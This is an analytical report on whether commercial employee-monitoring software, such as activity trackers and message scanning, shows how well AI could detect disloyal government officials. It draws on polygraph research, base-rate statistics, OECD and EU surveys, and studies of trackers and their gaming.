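# Commercial Employee Monitoring as a Measure of AI's Capacity for Loyalty Surveillance

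## What loyalty monitoring is and how to judge a stand-in for it

Loyalty monitoring means watching officials to find the ones likely to refuse orders, leak, defect or plot. Officials here means civil servants, police, soldiers and anyone else whose cooperation a government needs. Governments have long done this with informers, vetting interviews and the polygraph, a lie detector that records bodily responses while an examiner asks questions.

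Loyalty monitoring also occurs outside dictatorships. In *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, Marcus relayed a 2025 New York Times report that the bureau had questioned dozens of its staff and asked one senior employee about negative remarks on the director, Kash Patel. Patel had announced in April 2025 that he would use polygraphs to trace leaks to the press. In May 2026, after further reports, he told a Senate hearing that he did not order any polygraph tests, but several people familiar with the tests told the New York Times that he did (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026).

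None of this needs AI, but AI makes it cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems support authoritarian practices, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. A polygraph examiner sees one person at a time, while software can read every message that a ministry's staff send. It is hard to study how well software can identify disloyal staff from such material, because a government that tries it has little reason to publish the results. Employers are less secretive about workplace monitoring, the electronic collection and analysis of data on their staff. Vendors openly sell them tools that score activity, read messages, predict resignations and trace leaks. Some of these tools have a public record, which makes them a possible stand-in for the government systems.

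### Why rulers need other people

The case for caring about loyalty monitoring rests on the claim that even dictators rely on others, which is the starting point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI strategy research group Forethought. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions and a large workforce produces the wealth, so power lies with many people who can withhold their help. One of the report's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Forethought's later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, adds the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

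*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence over institutions step by step, describes two ways in which the police, intelligence services and army tie a government to human values. First, a government cannot antagonise these forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Second, their members can refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. The paper applies this point even to totalitarian states, because they too need people to staff their security services.

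This check is less reliable than it sounds. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explained why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He drew on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and so act on their guesses about what other soldiers will do. An army may dislike a regime and still enforce its orders because each soldier expects the others to. By the same logic, a tenth of an army can carry out a coup if the rest believe it has already won. Dissenters cannot easily find out how many others agree with them, because asking is dangerous.

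Monitoring software that makes it riskier to sound out a colleague could keep dissenters apart without correctly identifying any of them.

### Replacing people or watching them

A ruler who wants to escape this dependence can replace the people with AI, or can keep the people and monitor them.

The Forethought report is mainly concerned with replacement, in which AI workforces "singularly loyal" to one leader would carry out orders that human soldiers or clerks might refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same argument using the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. It points out that an undertaking of that size normally requires convincing its workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need. But the Forethought report ties replacement to AI much more advanced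 than that of April 2025, and to its deployment throughout armies and ministries.

Monitoring leaves officials in their posts and makes it harder for them to refuse together or leak undetected. It gets much less space in this literature. Forethought mentions expanded surveillance as one effect of cheap AI labour, reasoning that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance larger in scale, more pervasive and more accurate. Both passages are mainly about surveillance of the public and political opponents. A government could readily use the same tools on its own staff, who are in one respect easier to monitor because they do much of their work on systems it already controls.

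Monitoring could matter sooner than replacement for two reasons. It requires only software that can read and rank, not robot soldiers or an automated ministry. It also reduces an old weakness of security services, their reliance on human watchers who may sympathise, leak or refuse. If software does most of the reading, a ruler needs fewer of these watchers.

Unlike replacement, monitoring does not remove the need for loyal people, nor does it make anyone loyal, and it can only detect what leaves a trace. The South Korean crisis of 2024 lasted a single night. Commanders who decide whether to obey only when the order arrives may have written nothing beforehand that a program could find.

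### Why governments' own systems are hard to measure

Secrecy is the first obstacle to learning from government systems how well AI can monitor officials. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, October 2026) uses declassified slides and earlier official statements to piece together an account of a US programme. As of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate how trustworthy a person is. When Sternstein asked about criticism of these plans, the agency that vets holders of security clearances replied that its polygraph research involved no generative AI, no large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and no analysis of voices or fleeting facial expressions. It did not address other models on the slides, which researchers had been developing to scan speech and writing for signs of deception.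 Even a reporter who specialises in the subject therefore could not establish for certain which tools were still in development, and their error rates are harder to find out than their existence.

Even if a government opened its files, they might contain little evidence of how well its loyalty monitoring works. The best evidence for this comes from the polygraph, which US agencies have used for decades to screen staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science by an expert committee, found that the agencies did not collect data in a form that could be used to judge the test's accuracy. An agency cannot count the spies the test missed unless it later finds out which of the employees it cleared were spies. The committee also saw no stable agreement on what counted as success. Agencies sometimes judged the polygraph by whether it caught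 major security violations and sometimes by whether it drew out any admission, however minor.

A researcher could in principle run a proper trial on real officials, but it would put people under suspicion, most of them wrongly, and some would lose their careers. If the tool worked, anyone who wanted to monitor loyalty would also then have a tested way to do it.

### Finding a few people among many

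The same arithmetic applies to any tool of this kind, whether a bank or a ministry uses it. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, of whom 100 are true cases, for example people who really are planning to leak. The base rate, which is the share of true cases among everyone monitored, is then 1%. Suppose also that the software produces an alert, marking a name for human review, for 90% of the true cases (its recall) and 5% of the innocent staff (its false-positive rate).

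| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are true cases. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision is low mainly because true cases are rare. With 10 true cases instead of 100, the same software would produce 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, and precision would fall below 2%. At the original base rate, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct.

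Other ways of reporting the same result sound much better. The software classifies about 95% of the staff correctly, so a vendor could claim 95% accuracy, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99%. The phrase "false-positive rate" is also ambiguous. Surveys of banks often use it to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, which would make this tool's rate 85%, not 5%.

Researchers often report a single figure called the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen other person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the software in the example has an AUC of about 0.98. That is excellent by the standards of most prediction research, but about 85 of every 100 alerts would still flag an innocent person.

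An AUC does not specify the threshold for an alert. According to the National Research Council, the number of errors any diagnostic test makes depends on that threshold, the test's accuracy and the base rate. The statistician Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the council's committee, presented its findings in Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, using the example of an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency sets the polygraph to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two spies. Both settings fit a test with an AUC of about 0.90, on the same bell-curve assumption, and the committee found neither acceptable.

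The polygraph's accuracy says little about software that reads messages, which works from quite different evidence. The arithmetic applies to both.

A tool with 15% precision can still help a security office decide whom to investigate first. If the office picked 585 of the 10,000 staff at random, it would expect to find about six true cases, whereas the software's 585 contain 90. But dismissing everyone the software flagged would remove 495 innocent people, and a ruler who purged on that scale would risk antagonising the forces that Kulveit and colleagues say no government can safely antagonise.

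Calculating any of these figures also requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who actually leaked, resigned or broke the rules.

### Five questions to ask of a workplace tool

Five questions help to decide how much a workplace tool's record can reveal about loyalty monitoring.

1. What does the tool detect? It may look for an act that has already happened, such as the copying of a file, or for a future event, or for an attitude. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, and that accuracy in general screening is almost certainly lower, partly because the examiner does not know what to ask about. It found no plausible theory linking past conduct such as drug use to a different future act such as revealing secrets. A search for whoever leaked a particular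 document is an easier task than a search for people who might leak one someday.

2. Does anyone ever learn the truth? An employer finds out who resigned. It may never find out who considered leaking and thought better of it. The alert can also spoil the evidence: if a manager dismisses everyone whom the software marks, nobody will know what those people would have done.

3. Do the people under watch have reason to hide? Staff who see no harm in a measurement leave their behaviour as it was, and a tool tested on them may look better than it would against people trying to defeat it. The National Research Council warned that people can consciously alter every bodily response that a polygraph measures, and that the most serious offenders have the strongest motive to learn how. Fienberg's example assumed that none of the ten spies did so.

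4. What does an alert lead to? It may lead to a conversation, an investigation or a dismissal, and the cost of a false alert depends on which. Consequences also shape behaviour whether or not the tool works. According to the National Research Council, people who believe that a test will catch them may confess or hold back even if it has no validity, and no evidence suggested that a real polygraph draws more confessions than an inert machine that the examinee takes for one. A monitoring tool could therefore frighten officials into obedience while failing every test of accuracy, at least until they noticed that it did not work.

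5. Can outsiders see the results? A vendor's figure for its own product is weak evidence if nobody else can check the data, the threshold or the definition of a true case. Fienberg's committee wanted an impartial organisation, one with no responsibility for detecting deception, to run a considerable part of any new research on screening. Few workplace tools have had anything like that, but lawsuits, regulators and academic studies sometimes bring out figures that a security agency would keep to itself.

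## How many employers monitor staff: the OECD survey

Many employers time their staff's work, but fewer read what their staff write or say. The best comparison between countries comes from a survey of employers published in February 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. The survey, reported in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), covers algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone, at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

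The managers answered questions about fifteen uses of software. Four were for instructing staff, such as allocating schedules or tasks, four were for evaluating them, such as setting targets or sanctioning poor work, and seven were for monitoring them. Six of the monitoring uses covered working time, work speed, completion of tasks, location, fatigue, and health and safety. The seventh, which is the closest to loyalty monitoring, covered the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails".

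| Share of firms with | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the fifteen tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Any monitoring tool | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| A tool for the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |

The first two rows come from a later OECD policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. Overall adoption is similar across the four European countries, ranging from 76% in Italy to 81% in France.

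The last row comes from TUAC's summary of the survey, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). TUAC is the committee through which trade unions advise the OECD, and it campaigns for limits on such tools, so it has an interest in alarming numbers. The OECD's brief gives no country figures for this item, but it confirms that European firms are less likely to collect information from phone conversations or emails than to track working time, tasks or speed.

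The OECD notes that the tools behind the 90% figure for US firms do not necessarily use AI. It attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would probably count.

### Content monitoring and the gap between the US and Europe

Content monitoring covers what staff write or say, not only when and how much they work. A manager could truthfully report it even if the firm's reasons have nothing to do with loyalty. A call centre may record calls to train its staff, for example, or a hospital may scan outgoing emails for patient records. The published results do not separate these purposes or give the share of staff monitored, so a firm that records one sales line counts the same as a firm that reads every message. The survey may also undercount monitoring, since a mid-level manager may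 not know what the security department runs.

The difference between 55% and 6% is still large, and US firms' greater use of monitoring software in general explains only part of it. Among firms with any monitoring tool, about 61% in the United States monitor content or tone, compared with 25% in Japan and 9% in Europe.

Law explains part of this. Fisher Phillips' *International Privacy Laws* (2025), a set of slides from a US employment law firm, advises that federal law generally permits monitoring for a clear business reason. An employer can establish consent by stating in a handbook that staff should expect no privacy on company systems. Some US states are stricter about recording calls and require everyone on the line to consent. European employers must comply with data protection law, and in some countries worker representatives have a legal say over new monitoring software.

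But law cannot be the whole explanation. EU data protection law applies in both Malta and Sweden, yet 25% of workers in Malta report that their employer monitors calls or emails, compared with 6% in Sweden. These figures come from a survey of workers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) describe in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. The paper suggests that national restrictions may help keep monitoring low in Germany and Greece, but it also points to differences in how countries organise work. Japanese firms, which mostly operate outside EU law, report almost as little content monitoring as European ones.

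Firms that had adopted none of the tools gave cost as their main reason in every country. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where a lack of skills did. Mondaq's legal commentary *We lost you for a minute there* offers an explanation: workers whom an employer can dismiss at will are less likely to complain about surveillance, while European works councils, which represent staff within a company, often take up the issue. This is a lawyer's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the managers' answers.

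The way managers answered may also exaggerate the gap. According to the OECD's web page *AI and work*, 76% of US managers said that their firms provide ten or more of the fifteen tools. European firms most often had three to five, and Japanese firms most often had one. This means that more than half of US firms use the average tool on the list, so 55% for content monitoring is ordinary for the US. About a fifth of European firms use the average tool, so 6% for content monitoring is unusually low there. US firms may really buy nearly all the tools, or US managers may say yes more readily or count functions that came with their office software and that nobody has switched on.

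European firms' reluctance to monitor content is therefore better established than the ninefold size of the gap.

### Why workers and managers give different figures

The Joint Research Centre's survey covered 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. Across the EU, 37% of workers said their employer digitally monitors their hours, and 12% said it monitors their calls or emails. In the four European countries also covered by the OECD survey, 11% or 12% of workers said their employer monitors their calls or emails, about twice the share of firms whose managers reported monitoring content or tone.

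This is surprising, because workers should know less about monitoring than managers do. The survey question began with "To your knowledge", and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues warn that the figures may be too low because some workers do not know they are monitored. Only about half of the workers who reported monitoring said their employer had told them about it. In Australia, a University of Technology Sydney report, covered in Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026), concluded that most workers do not know the full extent to which they are monitored.

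There are at least three reasons why workers might nevertheless report more.

- **Wording.** An employer can monitor calls or emails by logging who contacted whom and when. The OECD item covers only content or tone.
- **Units.** The OECD counted firms and the Joint Research Centre counted people, and large employers monitor more. If the 6% of firms that monitor content were on average slightly more than twice as large as the rest, they would employ about 12% of the workers.
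- **Mistaken beliefs.** Some workers assume that their employer is watching when it is not.

In the United States the difference is reversed, with workers reporting less monitoring than firms. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, used a nationally representative survey of 1,273 workers from July 2024. In that survey, 68.5% of workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, compared with 90% of firms in the OECD survey. Part of the gap comes from small employers, which the OECD survey excluded. Only 43% of workers in organisations with fewer than 10 people reported monitoring, compared with 88% in organisations with 1,000 or more. Hertel-Fernandez treats all his figures as workers' perceptions, since workers can be unaware of monitoring or wrongly believe they are monitored.

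His survey had no question on content or tone, so it cannot confirm the 55%, but it does allow a rough check on the gap between the US and Europe. Of the 83% of US workers who regularly use a computer, phone or tablet for work, 52.1% said that their employer monitors that use, or about 43% of all US workers. In the EU, 14% of workers reported monitoring of their internet use, 12% of calls or emails and 11% of keystrokes, screens or documents. Depending on how far these groups overlap, between 14% and 37% of EU workers reported at least one of the three. The US rate is therefore at most about three times the EU rate, although the questions differ and none of them covers content alone.

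Two other results from the worker surveys bear directly on loyalty. Among US workers who reported monitoring, 31% thought their employer used it for discipline and 18% thought it was meant to discourage staff from discussing problems at work. Hertel-Fernandez also cites surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance by the employer in 14% of union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. The organisers may be biased because they are a party to the dispute, but their reports are relevant because a union drive is one of the few occasions when an employer has an obvious motive to find out which staff are working against it.

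Government staff are also among the more heavily monitored groups. Hertel-Fernandez found a disproportionately high rate of monitoring in US government jobs. In the EU, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that monitoring of computer use, calls, emails and online activity was relatively common in public administration and finance. Neither survey shows that governments use these systems to look for disloyalty.

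Results from other official surveys vary with the question asked. In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, summarised in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of workers said that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent. In financial services, 35% did. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker Data Rights* (2025) cites the same survey as finding that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of EU workers. In 2025, roughly a quarter of workers told EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, that algorithms supervise or monitor their own "work and behaviour". None of these questions measures the reading of messages separately. The OECD's web page on AI and work, which lists publications up to October 2026, still relies on the interviews from 2024.

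### Statistics from vendors and consultancies

Many of the percentages people cite come from weaker sources. Hertel-Fernandez lists several that often appear in American discussions. The consultancy Gartner found that the share of large businesses using monitoring tools had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. The market research firm IDC put the share at nearly 70% in 2022, but only among North American employers with at least 500 staff. PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that year that 37% of human resources leaders had introduced electronic monitoring of remote workers' productivity. The New York Times found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked productivity in some form.

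These figures count different things, so they do not contradict one another, but none describes employers in general. Hertel-Fernandez complains that much of what was known before his survey came from private research "without transparent methods". Unless a research firm discloses how it chose its respondents and what it counted as monitoring, readers cannot tell whether a rise from one year to the next is real.

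Secondary sources also repeat the figures without their dates and definitions. On the human resources website HRStacks, *2026 Employee Monitoring & Productivity Tracking Statistics* lists 90% and 55% for US firms, the same figures that the OECD obtained from interviews in 2024. It describes the OECD's item on "content or tone" as the monitoring of "calls and emails", a broader practice. Another HRStacks page, *Employee Privacy Statistics*, repeats IDC's figure without its year and gives 71% as the share of employees under digital monitoring, without naming a survey in that entry.

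Some of the research comes from companies that sell monitoring. Dtex, which makes software for detecting insider threats, commissioned a Harris Poll on Americans' attitudes to monitoring at work. eWeek, a technology news site, used its heading for the first result to tell employers they can monitor "user behaviors and activities". The pollster may have done its work properly, but a company that pays for a survey can choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Vendors also gain if employers believe their competitors already monitor staff.

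### Adoption and capability

Even a perfect count of the firms using the software would not measure how well it works. Managers' main reasons for not adopting tools were cost, staff resistance, concern for workers and a lack of skills, none of which depends directly on a tool's accuracy. Among managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved, but 27% said they or others could not follow the tools' logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. The survey did not compare these opinions with any independent record of whether the decisions were right.

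A firm in that position can keep paying for a tool that does not work. It may never learn which alerts were wrong, and it may value the tool for other reasons, such as frightening staff into caution or showing a regulator that it has taken precautions.

Low adoption also doesn't show that the technology is weak. Information Age reported that the government of the Australian state of Victoria proposed in July 2026 to ban the use of biometrics (measurements of the body, such as facial scans) to read workers' emotions. If the ban became law, employers who obeyed it would stop using such software however well it worked. The 6% figure for Europe doesn't show the limit of what the technology can do either. A program that sorts emails correctly for a firm in Ohio could do the same in Bavaria if it handled German equally well. A government could also exempt its own security services from rules that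 restrain private employers.

Adoption figures are a better guide to how much material employers already collect than to how capable their software is. A firm that uses software to read messages already has access to those messages, and one that records calls for training has an archive it could later search for other purposes. A firm that replaced its 2024 software with a much more capable language model would still count as one adopter in the next survey.

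## Activity trackers and productivity scores

An activity tracker is a program on a work computer that records when someone uses the keyboard and mouse and which applications and websites they open. Many also capture images of the screen. Unlike the content monitoring in the OECD survey, a tracker doesn't need to read what people write. It usually computes a productivity score from the recorded activity, which lets a manager compare staff without watching them.

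Research on trackers covers both whether the score measures work correctly and whether people behave differently because someone is watching them. These questions are easy to confuse, but a score can make people work harder even if it is wrong, or work worse even if it is accurate.

### How the software calculates a score

Hubstaff, a company that sells time-tracking software, publishes its method in its help pages.

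1. The program labels each second active if the person moves the mouse or presses a key, and inactive if not. It does not store which keys they press.
2. For every ten-minute block, it divides the active seconds by 600 to get an activity rate. Someone with 300 active seconds scores 50%.
3. After a long spell without any input (20 minutes by default), it treats the time as idle. Depending on the employer's settings, it either discards that time or lets the worker decide.
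4. It takes screenshots at random moments, one to three times every ten minutes, according to Hubstaff's *How to change screenshot frequency*. These do not enter the activity rate, but a manager can look through them.
5. A paid add-on sorts applications and websites into core work, non-core work and unproductive use, following categories that the employer can change. In an example from Hubstaff, an employee logs ten hours, of which 45 minutes went on unproductive sites and 30 minutes were a manual entry. The remaining time gives a productivity score of 87%.

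The add-on also ranks staff on a leaderboard and gives each person an engagement score, where 100 is typical for their type of job. A score somewhat above 100 is a good sign, but Hubstaff treats a very high one as a possible sign of burnout or cheating.

None of these steps measures the quality of the work. Hubstaff partly acknowledges this on its help page, which advises against quotas based on activity rates and explains that people who score 25% and 75% can both be working productively. But the same page tells customers that the feature shows "exactly how productive" their team is.

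The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Monitask's *How activity levels are calculated?* describes a rival product that counts ten-second periods instead of single seconds. A person who presses one key every ten seconds would score 10% on Hubstaff's desktop program and 100% on Monitask. They would also score 100% on Hubstaff's Chrome version, which counts 15-second periods.

### Why a reader scores below a typist

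Suppose two people work in the same contracts office. Ana spends an hour reading a 40-page contract. She scrolls for one minute and spends another typing a note about a clause that would have cost the firm a lot of money. Ben spends an hour retyping a table that a colleague could have exported in seconds, and he uses the keyboard or mouse for 45 minutes of that hour.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
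| Active seconds out of 3,600 | 120 | 2,700 |
| Activity rate | 3% | 75% |
| Time in applications classed as core work | 100% | 100% |
| Result | Caught a costly error | Copied an existing table |

Ana's activity rate is far lower, although her hour was worth much more. Sorting applications into categories does not fix this, because both workers used only approved software. The example is invented but not extreme. Hubstaff calculates that someone who types for 30 seconds and then watches a training video for the rest of a ten-minute block scores 5%. Monitask acknowledges that software developers can score lower than data-entry staff because they spend time thinking.

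Trackers also make the opposite mistake of counting breaks as work. *Active Time and Passive Time*, a help page from another vendor, ActivTrak, describes a man who leaves a spreadsheet open while he takes an eight-minute break. With the example's settings, the program records all eight minutes as productive. ActivTrak says it cannot tell what people are doing when they are not touching the computer, so it limits how long it counts such time.

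Scores built on other kinds of activity have similar problems. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with chronic illnesses and often worked through interpreters. She said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long. This is one employee's account, but it shows how measuring speed can penalize careful work.

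### Comparing scores with real output

Productivity scores should be easier to test than predictions of disloyalty, because many employers know what their staff produce. Few studies compare the scores with actual output. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) comes close. It covers 10,384 skilled employees of HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company, between April 2019 and August 2020.

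HCL measured working time and output with separate systems. A tracker called Sapience counted working time from keyboard and mouse use in approved applications and from meetings in the calendar. Another system recorded each person's output, such as the number of finished pieces of code that met the company's quality standards, as a percentage of their monthly target.

In March 2020 the company sent everyone home because of the pandemic. Average tracked time rose 39%, from 5.08 to 7.04 hours per working day, while average output fell slightly, from 100.8% to 100.3% of target. Staff were doing about the same amount of work in more time, but a manager who saw only the tracker's figures might have concluded that they were getting far more done. After adjusting for differences between employees, Gibbs and colleagues estimated that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%.

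Many of the staff probably did work longer hours, as the tracker indicated, since they spent more time in meetings and on coordination. But it would be a mistake to treat those hours as a measure of what they achieved.

The output measure also seems to have missed much of the difference between adequate and excellent employees, since at least half of the monthly records were exactly 100% of target. The published averages compare two periods, so they do not show how often, of two employees, the one with more tracked hours was also more productive. A manager who ranks staff by score needs to know this.

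George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they’re being monitored?* (2025) describes how a supplier of baby products in China gave its sales staff phones with GPS in 2019 and told them the phones would track their visits to shops. A technical fault delayed some of the phones, so the researchers could compare tracked and untracked staff over the same period. Tracked staff visited more shops and stayed longer, and their sales rose by about 4.75% on average. The best salespeople also made more visits, but their sales fell. They had abandoned effective routines in order to look busy, and had spread their time across less profitable customers.

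For that group the activity data pointed in the wrong direction. A manager who judged them by visits would have seen an improvement.

### Whether monitoring changes performance

The sales study found a gain on average, but most research has not. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The 2022 version covered more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. It found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but every type of monitoring tended to increase stress, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

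In the early version, the correlation between being monitored and stress was 0.19. If the monitored and unmonitored groups were equally large and their stress followed bell curves, a random monitored person would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The correlation with performance was 0.05, which is equivalent to about 53% on the same assumptions, and the true correlation could have been zero.

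These averages cover very different situations. In the early version, monitoring for safety or administrative purposes was associated with somewhat better performance (a correlation of 0.16). Monitoring that the employer never explained was associated with slightly worse performance (−0.07), although that result could be due to chance. Each figure is based on about a dozen samples or fewer.

König (2024) reviewed several strands of research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* and also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral, with slightly more strain and slightly worse job attitudes. König suggests the effects look small because opposite reactions cancel each other out.

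*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025), an experiment on the freelance marketplace Upwork, found no significant effect of surveillance on average, but large effects within particular groups. The researchers hired people to enter data and measured their output by the number of cells they filled in accurately. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe trials in advance, everyone first worked for two hours while software sent a screenshot and activity summary every ten minutes. The researchers then divided them into high and low performers and, for the next six hours, randomly varied whether the monitoring continued and whether they justified that decision by citing the person's earlier work.

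Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports results for 434 participants. High performers who were allowed to switch the monitoring off, but weren't told why, produced 17% less than those who stayed monitored. Scientific American puts the drop at nearly 20%. Their output did not fall when the researchers presented the change as a reward for good work. Low performers who had to keep the software on, and weren't told why, produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off.

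The same software therefore appeared to help one group and harm another, and the explanation mattered at least as much as the monitoring. The experiment had 434 people across six groups instead of the planned 780, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It also lasted only one working day. König told Scientific American that monitored people may briefly try harder and then return to their normal routines, so short trials could overstate any benefit.

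Some field evidence is more favourable to employers. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) found that remote workers in Kenya did better on unpaid parts of a task when monitoring was made more visible, with no change to the pay or the technology. Scientific American also mentions an Australian mining company that used headbands to track brainwaves and cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. The headbands monitored one physical state with an obvious link to accidents, which is a far narrower task than measuring productivity.

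ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* summarises a survey by the company Software Finder in which four in five managers thought monitoring made staff more productive. But tracked and untracked employees in the same survey rated their own productivity equally.

### When people follow the measured rule and break another

Even a device that measures the right thing accurately can have bad effects. In December 2017 the US government began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry electronic devices that log drivers' hours. Drivers could easily falsify the old paper logbooks, and officials expected the new devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

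Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this with records of four million roadside inspections and all crashes that carriers had to report to the federal government between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers, which mostly installed the devices only when the law required it, with eight large carriers that had used them for years. Among carriers with a single truck, violations of the limits on hours fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks.

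Drivers who could no longer hide extra hours probably drove faster to cover the same distance. The researchers call this offence displacement, meaning that drivers commit fewer of the offences the device records and more of those it does not. They are cautious about cause and effect because small and large carriers differ in many ways, and something else could have changed for the small ones at the same time. But a fall in hours violations is to be expected when logs are hard to falsify, and a regulator who looked only at that number would have judged the policy a success.

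### Monitoring and dishonesty

The truck drivers had a practical reason to break other rules, but monitoring may also weaken people's sense that they should follow rules at all. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose.

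The survey cannot show whether monitoring leads to misbehavior, because employers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be monitored electronically, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected monitoring cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who are monitored feel less responsible for their own conduct.

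The experiment supports a causal effect, but only on a small scale. Cheating on a short task for researchers carries little risk, whereas an official who leaks a document may go to prison. Employee deviance is also a very broad category. Thiel told Brink News that it includes anything from sabotage and theft to arriving late, and an increase in long lunches would not show that monitoring makes people more likely to leak.

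It does count against the assumption that monitoring can only make staff more obedient. A government that monitors already loyal officials could lose some of their goodwill, and it would have trouble noticing, since people who resent surveillance have good reason to hide their resentment.

### Faked activity

The simplest way to defeat an activity score is to fake activity. In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth- and investment-management unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024), the bank told the financial industry's regulator that it had reviewed allegations of simulated keyboard activity "creating impression of active work". Some people use a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that imitates mouse movement. Ravid told Scientific American that others tap the keyboard now and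 then while reading a book at lunch.

Nobody knows how common faking activity is. In the Software Finder survey, one in six workers admitted to using a mouse jiggler, and only one in five said that an activity tracker monitored them. If both figures refer to all workers, nearly as many people fake activity as are tracked, which is hard to believe unless many do it just to appear online in a chat program. Software Finder may have asked only tracked workers about jigglers, in which case the practice is much rarer overall. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on interviews and Reddit posts, confirms that workers use technical tricks against surveillance, but a study of that kind cannot estimate how many do.

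Vendors have responded with tools to detect faking. Hubstaff's add-on alerts managers when it finds software that imitates keyboard or mouse input. Hubstaff does not give a recall or false-positive rate on its help page. Recall would be difficult to establish because an employer, like an agency that screens for spies, rarely learns about the people it missed.

A person tapping a key over lunch is even harder to detect because the input is real. The employer would have to look at what the person produced, and an employer that can do that reliably has little need for the activity score.

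### What an activity score could reveal about loyalty

An activity score measures visible compliance, which is easy to count and, as the Wells Fargo case shows, easy to fake. Disloyal officials have no particular reason to be idle. An official who wants to obstruct an order can ask for more legal advice, call more meetings and circulate new drafts, all of which would raise the score. One who plans to leak a file may work long hours to gain access to it.

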